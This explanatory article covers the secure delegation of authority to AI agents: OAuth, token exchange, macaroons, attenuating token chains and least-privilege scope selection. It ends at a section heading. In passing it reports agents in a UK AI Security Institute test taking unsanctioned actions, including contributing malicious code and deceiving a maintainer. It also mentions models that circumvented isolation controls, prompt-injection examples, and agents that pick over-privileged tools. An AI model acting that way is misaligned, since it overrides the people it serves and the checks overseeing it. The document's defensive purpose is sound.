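# Bounded, Attested, Resource-Enforced and Revocable Delegation of Authority to AI Agents

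## Lending authority to an AI agent, and the four properties

A person or organisation delegates authority to an AI agent by giving it limited permission to act for them. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, for example by searching a database, sending a message or placing an order. Many of those actions involve something that belongs to somebody, such as a mailbox or a bank account, and the service that holds it refuses unauthorised access, so the agent has to borrow authority. Language models make mistakes, and anyone who writes text that a model will read may be able to steer it. Security engineers have therefore looked for ways of lending authority that stay safe even when the agent misbehaves or gives false information about itself.

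One such design gives the grant four properties. It is bounded (it covers only certain actions, amounts and times), attested (other parties can verify the evidence behind it), resource-enforced (the service that performs the action checks the limits) and revocable (the lender can withdraw it at any time). This list is a synthesis, not the wording of any one standard. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act through a user's online accounts, similarly calls for user authorisation that is "explicit, granular, task-specific, revocable" and no wider than the user's own rights, together with technical certification of the agent.

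### The parties, and Ana's purchase

Suppose Ana buys supplies for a small office. She lets a purchasing agent spend up to 400 euros at two named suppliers until Friday at 17:00. The agent splits the job between two sub-agents. One may only read prices, and the other may place orders up to 150 euros.

| Holder of the grant | Permitted actions at the two suppliers | Spending limit | End |
|---|---|---|---|
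| Purchasing agent | Read prices, place orders | 400 euros, including anything a sub-agent spends | Friday 17:00 |
| Price sub-agent | Read prices | 0 euros | Friday 17:00 at the latest |
| Ordering sub-agent | Place orders | 150 euros, counted towards the 400 | Friday 17:00 at the latest |

Ana is the principal, the person whose authority the agents borrow. She grants authority to the purchasing agent, which grants some of it to a sub-agent, and these grants form a delegation chain. Each step here narrows the grant, which engineers call attenuation. Each supplier's ordering service is a resource server, which holds the data or performs the action that an agent asks for. Both suppliers trust an authorization server, which issues credentials after checking what Ana allows.

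### One request through OAuth

OAuth, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, is the common system for lending access online. The older practice was to give the outside application one's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form. It gained far more access than it needed, and the owner could not limit how long the access lasted or what it covered. To shut out one application, the owner had to change the password, which shut out all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed everything the password protected.

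OAuth gives the application a credential of its own. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in at an authorization server that the site trusts, and she approves the request. The server then issues the printing service an access token, so the service never sees her password.

Ana's order can follow the same path. The purchasing agent's software first sends her browser to the authorization server with a description of the access it is requesting. Ana logs in and approves the request. The server returns an authorization code, which stands for her approval. The agent's software then contacts the server directly, authenticates, and presents the code. If the authentication succeeds and the code is valid, the server issues an access token. The agent attaches the token to its order, and the supplier's ordering service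 validates the token before accepting the order.

An access token is a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. Some tokens are references that the resource server uses to look up the permission, and others contain the permission itself in signed form. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including a thief. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope after the first one expires. This lets a job continue long after Ana has closed her browser.

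OAuth lets each service define what its scopes mean. If a supplier offers a single scope for placing orders, that scope doesn't include Ana's 400-euro limit, so the token would allow a 900-euro order that breaks her instructions. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* describes the general problem that a credential can authorise a class of actions while losing the conditions and purposes of the original permission. The report is an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops specifications for digital identity.

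### Impersonation and delegation

Ana could instead give the agent her own login. The supplier's records would then show that Ana placed the order, even if the agent chose the goods. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 extension of OAuth. The software is indistinguishable from the person within some set of rights. In delegation, the software keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that it represents the person.

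The difference can be visible in the token. To obtain a delegation token, the agent presents its own credential and Ana's token to the authorization server, which issues a new token. The subject field identifies Ana, and the actor field identifies the agent. The supplier can then record that the purchasing agent ordered toner for Ana. As Jones and colleagues point out, an impersonation token can also be narrow, short-lived or good for one use. However, it never preserves the record of who acted.

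*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a companion draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, defines delegation slightly differently. It gives the example of a night club that admits people who know a personal code. A member who tells a friend the code cannot later exclude the friend without changing the code for both, and the club cannot tell which of them came in. Under the draft's definition, a grant counts as delegation only if the lender can withdraw it separately from their own access and the service can attribute each use to the borrower. The two-field token meets the second condition but not necessarily the first, since a token can identify both parties and still be hard to cancel.

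In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, examined agents and found that impersonation was still common. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, written for the foundation, South (2025) reported that services often log an agent's request exactly as they would the user's own, and recommended replacing impersonation with explicit delegation. This is difficult with some agents because they operate a web browser as a person would, clicking through pages inside the user's session, and so bypass the controls that services place on software clients. Even where tokens are in use, McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent the actor across token types.

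Recording the agent's identity has limited use, because a sub-agent may exist for only a few seconds and nobody can fine or dismiss it. Bucci and colleagues argue in the problem-space report that responsibility must rest with whoever gave the agent its task, or with the provider of the agent or its model. The actor field is useful mainly because it helps trace an action back to them.

### What agents change

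*AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, observes that OAuth developed around a person who approves a request on the spot and one application that then calls one service. Many uses of agents still fit this pattern. South finds that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses tools inside one organisation while its user is present. Difficulties arise when agents run for a long time, work across organisations or hand work to other agents.

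A conventional program's steps are in its code, so an engineer can work out beforehand which permissions it needs. An agent usually receives a goal and finds the steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that two routes to the same goal may touch different resources and have different side effects, and that permission for one route need not cover the other. For example, an agent that pays bills the day before they fall due needs permission to move money, but a general permission to do so would also let it make a risky investment.

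Asking the person to approve every step is a poor remedy. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, an instruction that could produce hundreds of requests within seconds. People who face that many prompts start to approve them without reading, or grant broad access to make the prompts stop.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, shows how an agent can do more than anyone has authorised. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of the runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One tried to contribute malicious code to a public software project, and another began a campaign to deceive a project maintainer. The agents did not have to escape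 the test environment to do this, because its controls worked as built but permitted more than the task required. Because the exercise involved hacking, the rate is a poor guide to how often an office purchasing agent would exceed its authority. Bhushan contrasts the case with evaluations at OpenAI in which models circumvented isolation controls. Granting an agent narrower authority addresses the first kind of incident, but the second also requires checks that the agent cannot get around.

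Agents can also take direction from what they read. A language model receives both its instructions and its source material as text. If a supplier's price page contains the sentence "the buyer has approved a larger order", the purchasing agent may act on it. Zhou and Zhang separate influence from authority, so that a page may properly affect which product the agent picks but cannot expand what Ana has allowed. This separation is hard to maintain inside the model, which is one reason to place the check outside it.

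Each time an agent delegates work, it adds a step between the person and the action. When the ordering sub-agent contacts a supplier, the supplier has to verify that the sub-agent's authority traces back to Ana, who never approved it by name. Work may also outlast its approval. A sub-agent can continue after the purchasing agent has changed its plan, and a queued order can go out after Ana has changed her mind. If a confirmation is lost, a retry may repeat an order that had already succeeded.

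### What each property prevents

A bounded grant gives an agent only part of the principal's authority, which limits what a mistake or a successful manipulation can affect. The purchasing agent may misread a page or follow a planted instruction, but its grant does not cover a third supplier or a total above 400 euros. In the simplest example, from the draft by Bucci and colleagues, someone who wants an agent to check a bank balance should not give it permission to spend.

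Attestation prevents an agent from gaining access through unproven claims about its own identity, purpose or permissions. For example, the ordering sub-agent could tell a supplier that Ana had approved 1,000 euros. That claim might be an error, an invention or text picked up from a web page. An attested grant lets the supplier ignore the claim and check evidence that the agent cannot forge, such as a signature from the authorization server. In stricter designs, the evidence also covers which software is running and on which machine.

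Where a limit is enforced also matters. If the 400-euro limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the model may misread it or overlook it in a long document. A check inside the agent's program is more reliable, but an attacker who controls that program or has stolen its token can bypass the check. Resource enforcement puts the decision at the supplier's ordering service, which every order must pass through, so the agent cannot avoid the limit by ignoring it.

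Revocability prevents authority from lasting longer than the reason for it. If Ana learns on Wednesday that a colleague has already bought the toner, she should be able to end the purchasing agent's grant at once, without closing her own supplier accounts or waiting for Friday. *Delegation Rights* asks that revocation invalidate active credentials and also stop pending automated work. Stopping pending work is much harder, because an order already on its way may no longer depend on any credential.

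Each property depends on the others. An agent can ignore a limit that the resource server doesn't check, and without evidence, the server has to rely on the agent's word. Revocation has no effect at a server that never learns of it.

### Older roots

The ideas are much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that security engineers still use. Least privilege, the principle behind bounded grants, means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Complete mediation, the principle behind resource enforcement, means that the system must check authority for every access to a protected object. Agents complicate both principles because the minimum permissions change as an agent revises its plan, and one action may affect several services, each of which needs a check.

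The same paper distinguishes two ways of recording permissions. In a list-oriented system, each object has a list of the users who may reach it. In a ticket-oriented system, each user holds unforgeable tickets, or capabilities, and presents one to prove the right to use the object it names. With capabilities, the resource server checks whether the request carries valid permission instead of who is asking. This suits agents that come and go, because no administrator has to add each one to a list. It also helps against the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for another purpose.

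Marc Stiegler, a researcher on capability systems, asked what people rely on when they share things in ordinary life. The problem-space report by Bucci and colleagues gives seven requirements from this work. People must be able to share without delay, share only part of what they hold, pass on what they have received, combine permissions from different sources, take a permission back, hold someone responsible for its use, and share across organisations that do not trust each other. Partial sharing and withdrawal correspond to bounded and revocable grants, and responsibility needs the kind of evidence that attestation provides. The other four requirements make delegation practical, but they also affect safety. When a system forbids a borrower from passing on part of a permission, the borrower tends to share a password or relay requests for somebody else, and the record of who did what is lost.

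### Five ways for delegated authority to fail

In the Decentralized Identity Foundation's 2026 draft *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp cover much of the same material by describing how delegation can fail. They list five categories of failure, in which authority is not properly bounded, attested, enforced, authenticated or interpreted. They argue that time makes all five worse, because authority that was valid when a server issued a credential may no longer be valid when the agent acts. The draft does not measure how often each failure occurs.

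"Bounded" means nearly the same in both schemes. Under "enforced", both require a check at the moment of action, but the four-part statement also specifies where the check belongs. Revocation is not a separate category in the draft, which classes a missing end date as a failure of bounding and slow revocation as a failure of enforcement. Making it a separate property is useful in practice because a grant can be narrow and strictly checked but still impossible to revoke.

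The meaning of "attested" differs more between the draft and the four-part statement. In the draft, it refers mainly to a verifiable record that links an action to the permission behind it, so that an auditor can later reconstruct the chain. In the four-part statement, it refers to evidence that a resource server can check before it acts, which includes much of what the draft classifies as authentication. One of the draft's cases involves both uses. A deployed system signed the permission and the request separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid set of permissions. Covering both with a single signature prevented the substitution and linked the request to its permission in the record.

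None of the four properties corresponds to the fifth category. Suppose the purchasing agent spends 90 euros at an approved supplier on envelopes of the wrong size. The grant is valid, the evidence is sound and the supplier has checked everything it should, but Ana did not want those envelopes. The limits cap how much such a misunderstanding can cost her, and revocation can prevent another, but checking the agent's authority will not detect the misunderstanding.

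The draft also points out that revocation depends on somebody being able to revoke. If Ana falls seriously ill on Wednesday and nobody else is authorised to act for her, her agent's credentials remain valid until the grant expires on Friday at 17:00. Bucci and colleagues propose that services take account of a principal's "subject agency state", a signal with five values from normal to permanently incapacitated. Software would infer the state from presence, responsiveness and patterns of behaviour. They leave open who would have the authority to determine it.

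## Limiting a grant and narrowing it at each hand-over

Ana can state her grant in one sentence, but a supplier's software needs each limit as a separate value to compare with an order. When the purchasing agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, the supplier also needs to confirm that the sub-agent's limits are no looser than the purchasing agent's.

### What a grant can limit

| Limit | Ana's purchase | Does a general "place orders" scope include it? |
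|---|---|---|
| Action | Read prices, place orders | Yes |
| Object | Her office's customer account | Usually, because she logged in to that account |
| Argument values | None so far, though she could fix the delivery address | No |
| Amount | 400 euros in all | No |
| Recipient | Two named suppliers | Only if each supplier has its own token |
| Time | Until Friday at 17:00 | Only as the token's expiry |
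| Onward delegation | To two sub-agents, who may not pass it on | No |

A scope is a short label that leaves out most of these limits. If an agent asked to send one reply to an accountant obtains a "send mail" scope, it can send any message to any address with any attachment, any number of times until the token expires. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from Slack, a workplace messaging service. The standard permission to send a message typically lets an agent write to anyone in the workspace, even when the task has a single recipient.

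Limits can also apply to the data a service returns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends restricting how much of a service's response reaches the model and blanking out sensitive fields. For example, the price sub-agent does not need the office's old invoices, even if the supplier's website shows them next to the prices.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth also known as RFC 9396, lets software request access with a structured record instead of a label. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, adapts that format for agents. Each record lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may pass to them. The ordering part of Ana's grant could look like this:

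```
"place_order": {
  "supplier": { "constraint_type": "one_of", "values": ["A", "B"] },
  "item":     { "constraint_type": "wildcard" },
  "total":    { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 400 }
}
```

The wildcard allows any item. Once a record constrains any argument of a tool, the supplier must reject a call that contains an argument the record does not list. An agent therefore cannot add a "pay in instalments" field that Ana never considered. The supplier must also reject a call that omits a listed argument, because the supplier would have no value to check.

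The record above doesn't express everything Ana wants. Its range applies to each order separately, so two orders of 300 euros would both pass. Enforcing a running total requires somebody to keep count, which is a separate problem. Other limits depend on facts that nobody knows when the grant begins. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to transfer a quarter of one bank balance to another bank. No fixed scope can express that amount, because it depends on what the balance turns out to be.

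### The rule for a chain

Let C(T) be the set of calls that a token T permits, where a call means a tool together with all its argument values. Niyikiza gives the core rule as C(child) ⊆ C(parent), which means that the parent token already permitted every call that the child token permits. Similar rules cover time and depth. If T₀ is the token from the authorization server, and T₁, T₂ and so on are the tokens that successive agents derive from it, then at every link:

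```
C(Tᵢ) ⊆ C(Tᵢ₋₁)
expiry(Tᵢ) ≤ expiry(Tᵢ₋₁)
remaining depth(Tᵢ) < remaining depth(Tᵢ₋₁)
```

Remaining depth is the number of further hand-overs that a token allows. In Niyikiza's draft, each token records its current depth and a maximum depth. The current depth rises by exactly one at each hand-over, and a holder may lower the maximum but never raise it. If Ana sets the maximum to one, the purchasing agent can create tokens for its two sub-agents, but the sub-agents cannot create any more.

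A holder can narrow a grant by leaving out a tool, so the price sub-agent's token can omit the ordering tool. But leaving out a condition widens the grant. Without the list of suppliers, for example, the ordering sub-agent's token would permit orders from any supplier. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) therefore requires every condition on a parent token to appear on the child token, with a value at least as strict.

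Hassan also requires the service to compare every adjacent pair of links. Suppose an agent with a limit of 400 euros issued a token for 600, and the holder of that token issued another for 500. A service that compared only the last two links would accept the reduction from 600 to 500. Under Hassan's rules, the service rejects the whole chain if any link is invalid. If a job needs more authority, the person has to approve a new grant.

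Even a valid chain only sets an upper limit. The authority that counts when an order arrives is:

```
C(T₀) ∩ C(T₁) ∩ … ∩ C(Tₙ) ∩ (the principal's current rights) ∩ (the resource's own policy)
```

If Ana's employer removes her purchasing rights on Thursday, her agent should lose them too, even though its token is valid until Friday. The token cannot show that her rights have changed, because the server signed it earlier in the week. Similarly, if a supplier requires a phone call for orders above 100 euros, that requirement still applies even though the ordering sub-agent's limit is 150 euros. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) states the rule that local policy can lower the limit in a credential but never raise it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) takes a similar approach, adding delegation on top of an organisation's existing access rules so that a request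 has to pass both.

When every link obeys the rule, the intersection of the links is simply the last token. *Bounded Agents* (2026) calculates the intersection anyway, so that an attempt to widen a grant has no effect. A scope there has permitted resources R, permitted actions A, permitted classes of data D, and a set X of combinations of actions that the agent must not perform. Combining two scopes gives:

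```
(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)
```

The combined scope keeps only the permissions found in every grant in the chain, along with every prohibition found in any of them. Suppose the purchasing agent, which may read prices and place orders, writes a sub-agent a grant to read prices and cancel orders. The sub-agent may then only read prices. Legitimate work can continue despite the badly written grant, whereas Hassan's rule would reject the chain. The advantage of rejection is that somebody notices the error, which may be the first sign that an attacker has taken over an agent.

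### How macaroons make conditions permanent

A rule against widening a grant needs a mechanism that holders cannot bypass. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, provide a simple one. They use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Nobody can feasibly compute the code for a message without the key, and the code does not reveal the key.

Suppose the authorization server and a supplier share a secret key K. The server builds Ana's grant in four steps:

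```
s₀ = HMAC(K,  "grant 7311")
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier is A or B")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "total spending is at most 400 euros")
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time is before Friday 17:00")
```

Each result becomes the key for the next step. The purchasing agent receives the grant's identifier, the three conditions as readable text, and the final signature, s₃, but not the earlier signatures. To check the token, the supplier starts from K, repeats the four steps and compares its result with s₃. If they match, the supplier tests the order against each condition.

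To limit the ordering sub-agent, the purchasing agent computes one more step without contacting anyone:

```
s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "this order is at most 150 euros")
```

The purchasing agent gives the sub-agent the identifier, the four conditions and s₄. To remove the 150-euro condition, the sub-agent would need s₃, the signature for a token with only the first three conditions, but it cannot work back from s₄ to s₃. Similarly, the purchasing agent cannot remove Ana's deadline, because it would need s₂ and cannot work back to it from s₃. To delete the 400-euro condition from the middle, it would need s₁ to recompute the deadline step. Changing the text of a condition fails for the same reason.

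Adding a looser condition has no effect either. If the sub-agent appends "this order is at most 900 euros", the supplier checks that condition along with all the others, so the earlier 150-euro limit still applies. With macaroons, therefore, nobody has to decide whether a new condition is narrower than an old one.

This simplicity has drawbacks. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that every service that verifies a macaroon holds the key that can create one. If both of Ana's suppliers had K, Supplier A could create a grant for spending at Supplier B. Giving each supplier its own key prevents this but requires a separate token for each. The supplier must also be able to interpret every condition, because a condition can be any test that a service can evaluate. A macaroon is also a bearer token.

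### Public keys, and narrowing through a server

Biscuit, a later design, also adds conditions to a grant but replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Each block of conditions includes a new public key, and the holder uses the matching private key to sign the next block. A supplier can verify the chain with the issuer's public key but cannot use that key to create grants. Conditions are rules written in a variant of Datalog, a logic programming language, so every service that checks a Biscuit has to run a logic engine.

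The Attenuating Authorization Tokens in Niyikiza's draft also use public keys, but they fit the signed tokens that many OAuth systems already handle. The authorization server issues a root token containing the purchasing agent's public key. To create a token for the ordering sub-agent, the purchasing agent lists the narrower permissions, an expiry no later than its own, the new depth and the sub-agent's public key. It adds a hash of the parent token, a short fingerprint that prevents anyone from substituting a different parent, and signs the result with its private key. The sub-agent presents the whole chain, and the supplier checks each signature, hash and reduction in authority without needing a network connection.

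In the draft's example, the root token lets an agent read two quarterly reports and search an index for an hour. The derived token lets its holder read one of the reports for half an hour. Niyikiza submitted the draft as an individual proposal, and it is not a standard.

Token exchange, the OAuth extension by Jones and colleagues, can narrow a grant differently. The purchasing agent asks the authorization server for a new token with a narrower scope, and the server decides whether to issue it.

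| Method | Who narrows the grant | What a supplier needs in order to check it | Form of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Any holder, offline | The secret key behind the token | Any test the supplier can evaluate |
| Biscuit | Any holder, offline | The issuer's public key and a logic engine | Datalog rules |
| Attenuating Authorization Token | A holder with depth remaining, offline | The issuer's public key | Typed limits on a tool's arguments |
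| Token exchange | The authorization server, on request | A way to validate the server's token | Whatever the server supports |

Niyikiza objects to token exchange because every hand-over needs a round trip to the server, so the whole chain stops if the server goes down. That matters for an agent that creates hundreds of short-lived helpers, or for one with a poor connection. Ana's job has only two hand-overs, so the two extra requests would hardly be noticeable, and they would let the server check her current rights each time and keep a record of every token. With offline narrowing, the authorization server may have no record of the sub-agents' tokens, which makes them harder to cancel individually.

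Under all of these methods, the agent that narrows a grant keeps its own broader authority. After creating a 150-euro token, the purchasing agent still has its own token for 400 euros, so narrowing protects against a compromised sub-agent but not against a compromised purchasing agent. Neil, a participant on the OAuth mailing list, asked Niyikiza what prevents a sub-agent from replaying a parent token to one of the agents above it. The sub-agent has copies of the parent tokens because it has to present the full chain. It cannot use them directly at a supplier, since the draft requires a signature from the private key that belongs to the last token in the chain. Another agent that accepted a parent token without such a signature could still be fooled. Hassan acknowledges that broader parent credentials remain valid under his profile too, and lists short lifetimes, tying tokens to their holders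 and published status lists as ways to reduce the risk.

### Deciding whether one condition is narrower than another

Macaroons accumulate conditions, which avoids having to compare them. Attenuating Authorization Tokens restate the limits at each link, so anyone can read the current authority from the last token, but the supplier has to compare each restated limit with the one before. The comparison is easy for numbers and lists. A maximum of 150 is narrower than one of 400, and a list containing only Supplier A is narrower than one containing A and B.

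Text patterns and logical expressions are much harder to narrow safely. The March 2026 version of Niyikiza's draft allowed file patterns, regular expressions, negations and expressions in a small programming language. One danger was that an added condition could widen the grant. Suppose the parent's expression is "total at most 400" and a sub-agent appends "and supplier is A, or true". The language groups "and" before "or", so the result means "(total at most 400 and supplier is A), or true", which accepts every order. That version required parentheses around the parent's expression and around each addition, which would confine the "or" to the new part.

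Negation causes a different error. If a parent token excludes suppliers C and D, a child that excludes only C has a shorter list but more authority, because it permits orders from D. The March draft allowed a child to copy a negation exactly but rejected any change to it, even one that narrowed the grant. The June version removed patterns, regular expressions, negations and program expressions from the core set. Communities can still register additional types if each has a comparison procedure that always finishes, gives the same answer in every implementation and never accepts a wider condition as a narrower one. The procedure may reject some conditions that are narrower.

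Hassan takes this further for scopes. A scope is a set of labels, and the service compares them character by character, with no wildcards or hierarchy. An agent with the label "orders" can drop it but cannot replace it with "orders:toner", because the service has no basis for treating the second label as part of the first. Hassan also bans durations in months, since months differ in length and two services might get different results when comparing the same two periods.

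Madhira tries to keep more expressive power with four types of constraint, each with its own test and narrowing rule.

| Type | Possible use in Ana's grant | What a later holder may do |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | Order total at most 400 euros | Lower the ceiling |
| Time window | Until Friday at 17:00 | Choose a period inside the window |
| List of values | Suppliers A and B | Remove allowed values or add forbidden ones |
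| Text pattern | Products whose codes begin with "office/" | Match a subset of the same strings |

A request must satisfy every constraint, and the service refuses it if the service doesn't recognize a constraint's type or the request lacks information that a constraint refers to. Madhira gives the example of an insurer whose agent may settle car claims for between $500 and $5,000. A repair company's software accepts a settlement of $3,200 after checking the signature, time, amount and type of claim, and refuses one of $7,500.

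This works only if both organisations mean the same thing by "amount". One supplier might call the field "total" and another "order value". Without an agreed translation, the software would find the expected field missing and refuse a valid order. Madhira proposes a small shared vocabulary that every system would have to support, with extra vocabularies for industries such as insurance and aerospace.

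Refusing unfamiliar names is safe, but two organisations can also use the same name for different quantities. If Ana's 400-euro limit includes tax and a supplier's "total" excludes it, an order with a total of 400 euros would pass every comparison but cost her 476 euros at a tax rate of 19 percent. No narrowing rule can detect this discrepancy, so a shared vocabulary has to specify such details in its definitions.

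The problem is smaller inside one organisation. *Delegation as Data* describes a demonstration with OpenClaw, an AI agent, and Cedar, a language for access rules. Before the main agent starts a sub-agent, it records which actions, file paths and commands the sub-agent may use and when the permission ends. A checkpoint then tests each of the sub-agent's actions against this record and the organisation's standing rules. All the agents use the same vocabulary because one set of rules governs them. However, the main agent decides how much to delegate, so a record that permits too much would still take effect, within the limits of the main agent's own authority.

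### Choosing limits before the plan exists

All these mechanisms preserve limits that somebody has already chosen. Choosing them is difficult because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, an agent often receives authority before its plan is complete. Whoever sets the limits therefore risks either stopping the agent from finishing its task or granting so much authority that the limits offer little protection.

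MiniScope, the system by Zhu and colleagues, waits for a plan and then calculates the permissions. It first takes the published list of operations that each OAuth scope allows and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If everything that one scope allows is also allowed by another, the smaller scope goes below the larger one. The agent then submits the operations it intends to perform, and MiniScope chooses a set of scopes that covers all of them at the lowest cost:

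```
minimise    Σ cost(v) · x(v)
subject to  at least one chosen scope covers each planned operation
```

Here x(v) is 1 if the system chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and each scope is weighted by the number of operations it allows. The calculation is necessary because scopes overlap, so picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately may not give the smallest overall set. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

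MiniScope requires the user to approve any scope the agent does not yet have, and it keeps the real credentials away from the agent. The approval step depends on the user noticing an unexpected request. In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope detects that the new plan needs full access to the mailbox, and the user sees the unexpected request and declines it.

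Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They compared it with language models that received the same plan and list of scopes and were told to choose the least privilege. The proprietary models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched MiniScope's answer in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and two open models did so in 20 to 34 percent. On tasks that spanned several services, the models' choices allowed on average between 1.12 and 2.19 times as many operations as MiniScope's. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so these figures probably understate what a current model can do. MiniScope still has the advantages of being cheap and repeatable. It added 1 to 6 percent to the running time, while asking GPT-5 cost about 6 cents per request on the multi-service tasks.

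The researchers also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only to read mail, which required permissions covering 32 operations, but it requested permissions covering 50, including changing and deleting mail. These findings are stronger evidence of a practical problem than the synthetic tests because they come from real products.

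In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18 and 60 percent of requests, depending on their habits. One simulated user, a language model instructed to be careful about security, faced a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each operation. That is still a lot of interruptions, and South's warning about people who approve without reading applies.

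These results measure "least privilege" narrowly, by counting operations, so permission to delete a mailbox is treated as no worse than permission to list its folders. MiniScope also merges scopes that allow the same operations on different objects, such as reading public calendar events and reading the user's own, although reading the user's own exposes more private information. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Two sets of scopes may have equal cost while neither contains the other, so somebody must then decide which kind of access matters more. The cost formula can use other weights, but people have to supply them.

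Other methods start from the task instead of a finished plan. In semantic scope selection, which Zhou and Zhang describe from work by El Helou and colleagues, the server issues a token whose scopes are close in meaning to the task. The CAPMAS system combines this selection with macaroons, which prevent later agents from expanding the selected scopes but do not correct a poor initial selection. If the server matches "buy toner" with a scope that also allows changes to the office's payment details, the grant can still be too broad even if every hand-over follows the narrowing rule.

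*Beyond OAuth* proposes deriving the authorisation from the wording of the task. A request to move a quarter of a balance permits the steps that faithfully carry it out, and the permission then ends. This could handle limits that scopes cannot express. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns, however, that it can be unclear how to divide a task into permitted steps, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permission than the user intended. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) recommends translating the instructions into a structured form that people can inspect, so Ana could catch a mistake before the agent acts.

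Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes setting the limits using a fixed ceiling for each job role, a classifier that estimates what the task needs, and a list of combinations that policy forbids. The ceiling limits the damage when the classifier is wrong. Training may also help agents choose limits for their own sub-agents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a task in which an agent split the work of reading satellite images, checking survey data and interpreting a legal boundary among three sub-agents. The trained model gave each sub-agent fewer tools and a smaller workspace than the untrained model did, and the task still succeeded. This single illustrative case shows that narrower grants can work, but not how often they cause failures.

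### A better plan may need less authority

MiniScope finds the smallest permission for the plan it receives, but that plan may be more intrusive than the job requires. Suppose the purchasing agent decides to find toner prices by downloading the office's past invoices. The tightest grant for that plan still includes the invoices. A plan to read the public price list instead could expose less, even with a slightly loose grant.

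*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that language-model agents frequently select tools with more privilege than they need, and that ordinary safety training does not reliably prevent this. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that the tendency is stronger after a temporary failure. For example, an agent whose first attempt times out may switch to an administrator's tool when it could have tried again. Additional training reduced unnecessary privilege use without lowering performance, so the tendency seems to be correctable. Until it is corrected, a system that grants whatever a plan requires will grant too much privilege when the plan uses a needlessly powerful tool.

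Planning and permission therefore need to influence each other. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Prudentia, that gives the agent policies and data labels while it plans, so that it can prefer a route that needs fewer approvals. Another approach is to grant authority in stages. Ana could first allow the agent only to read prices, then approve ordering once it has shown her a basket. The agent can explore freely in the first stage because it cannot spend anything. However, staging adds an approval, and a mistaken refusal may stop useful work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of such systems should measure false refusals and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

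### Would it be safer to forbid onward delegation?

If the maximum depth is zero, only the purchasing agent can use Ana's grant, and a supplier never needs to examine a chain. This looks like the most cautious choice, and it is sensible for a job that one agent can do alone.

When the agent does use helpers, the ban on further delegation stops it from issuing them a narrower token, but it can still hand them the work. The purchasing agent can give the ordering sub-agent its own 400-euro credential, or relay the sub-agent's requests under its own name. Niyikiza argues more generally that if a depth limit is too low, holders cannot legitimately issue narrower tokens and have more reason to reuse broader ones. The password sharing that Bucci and colleagues describe among people has the same cause. Tying a token to a private key makes it harder to copy but does not prevent relaying. This argument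 is about incentives, and its strength depends on how easily an agent can get around the ban.

Madhira defends a more limited prohibition. He accepts delegation inside one organisation but advises against it between organisations, because a chain of signatures shows where authority came from but not who controlled the software that used it. He argues that an outside company's agent should act under its own authorisation. Hassan's draft supports delegation between organisations. In its example, a person asks an agent to arrange a car rental, and that agent engages another company's agent, which contacts the rental service. Without a chain, the rental service has no proof that the person authorised anything.

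Separate authorisation makes it clearer which company is responsible for each step, but it can bring back the confused deputy problem. If the second company's agent rents cars with its own broad authority, a false request from anyone upstream may lead it to rent one for the wrong person. A delegation chain would limit that agent to what the customer had allowed. Where the companies have no agreement about responsibility or vocabulary, Madhira's advice is easier to follow, provided the second company checks each customer's request before using its own credentials.

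## Proving who granted authority, who holds it and what software is running

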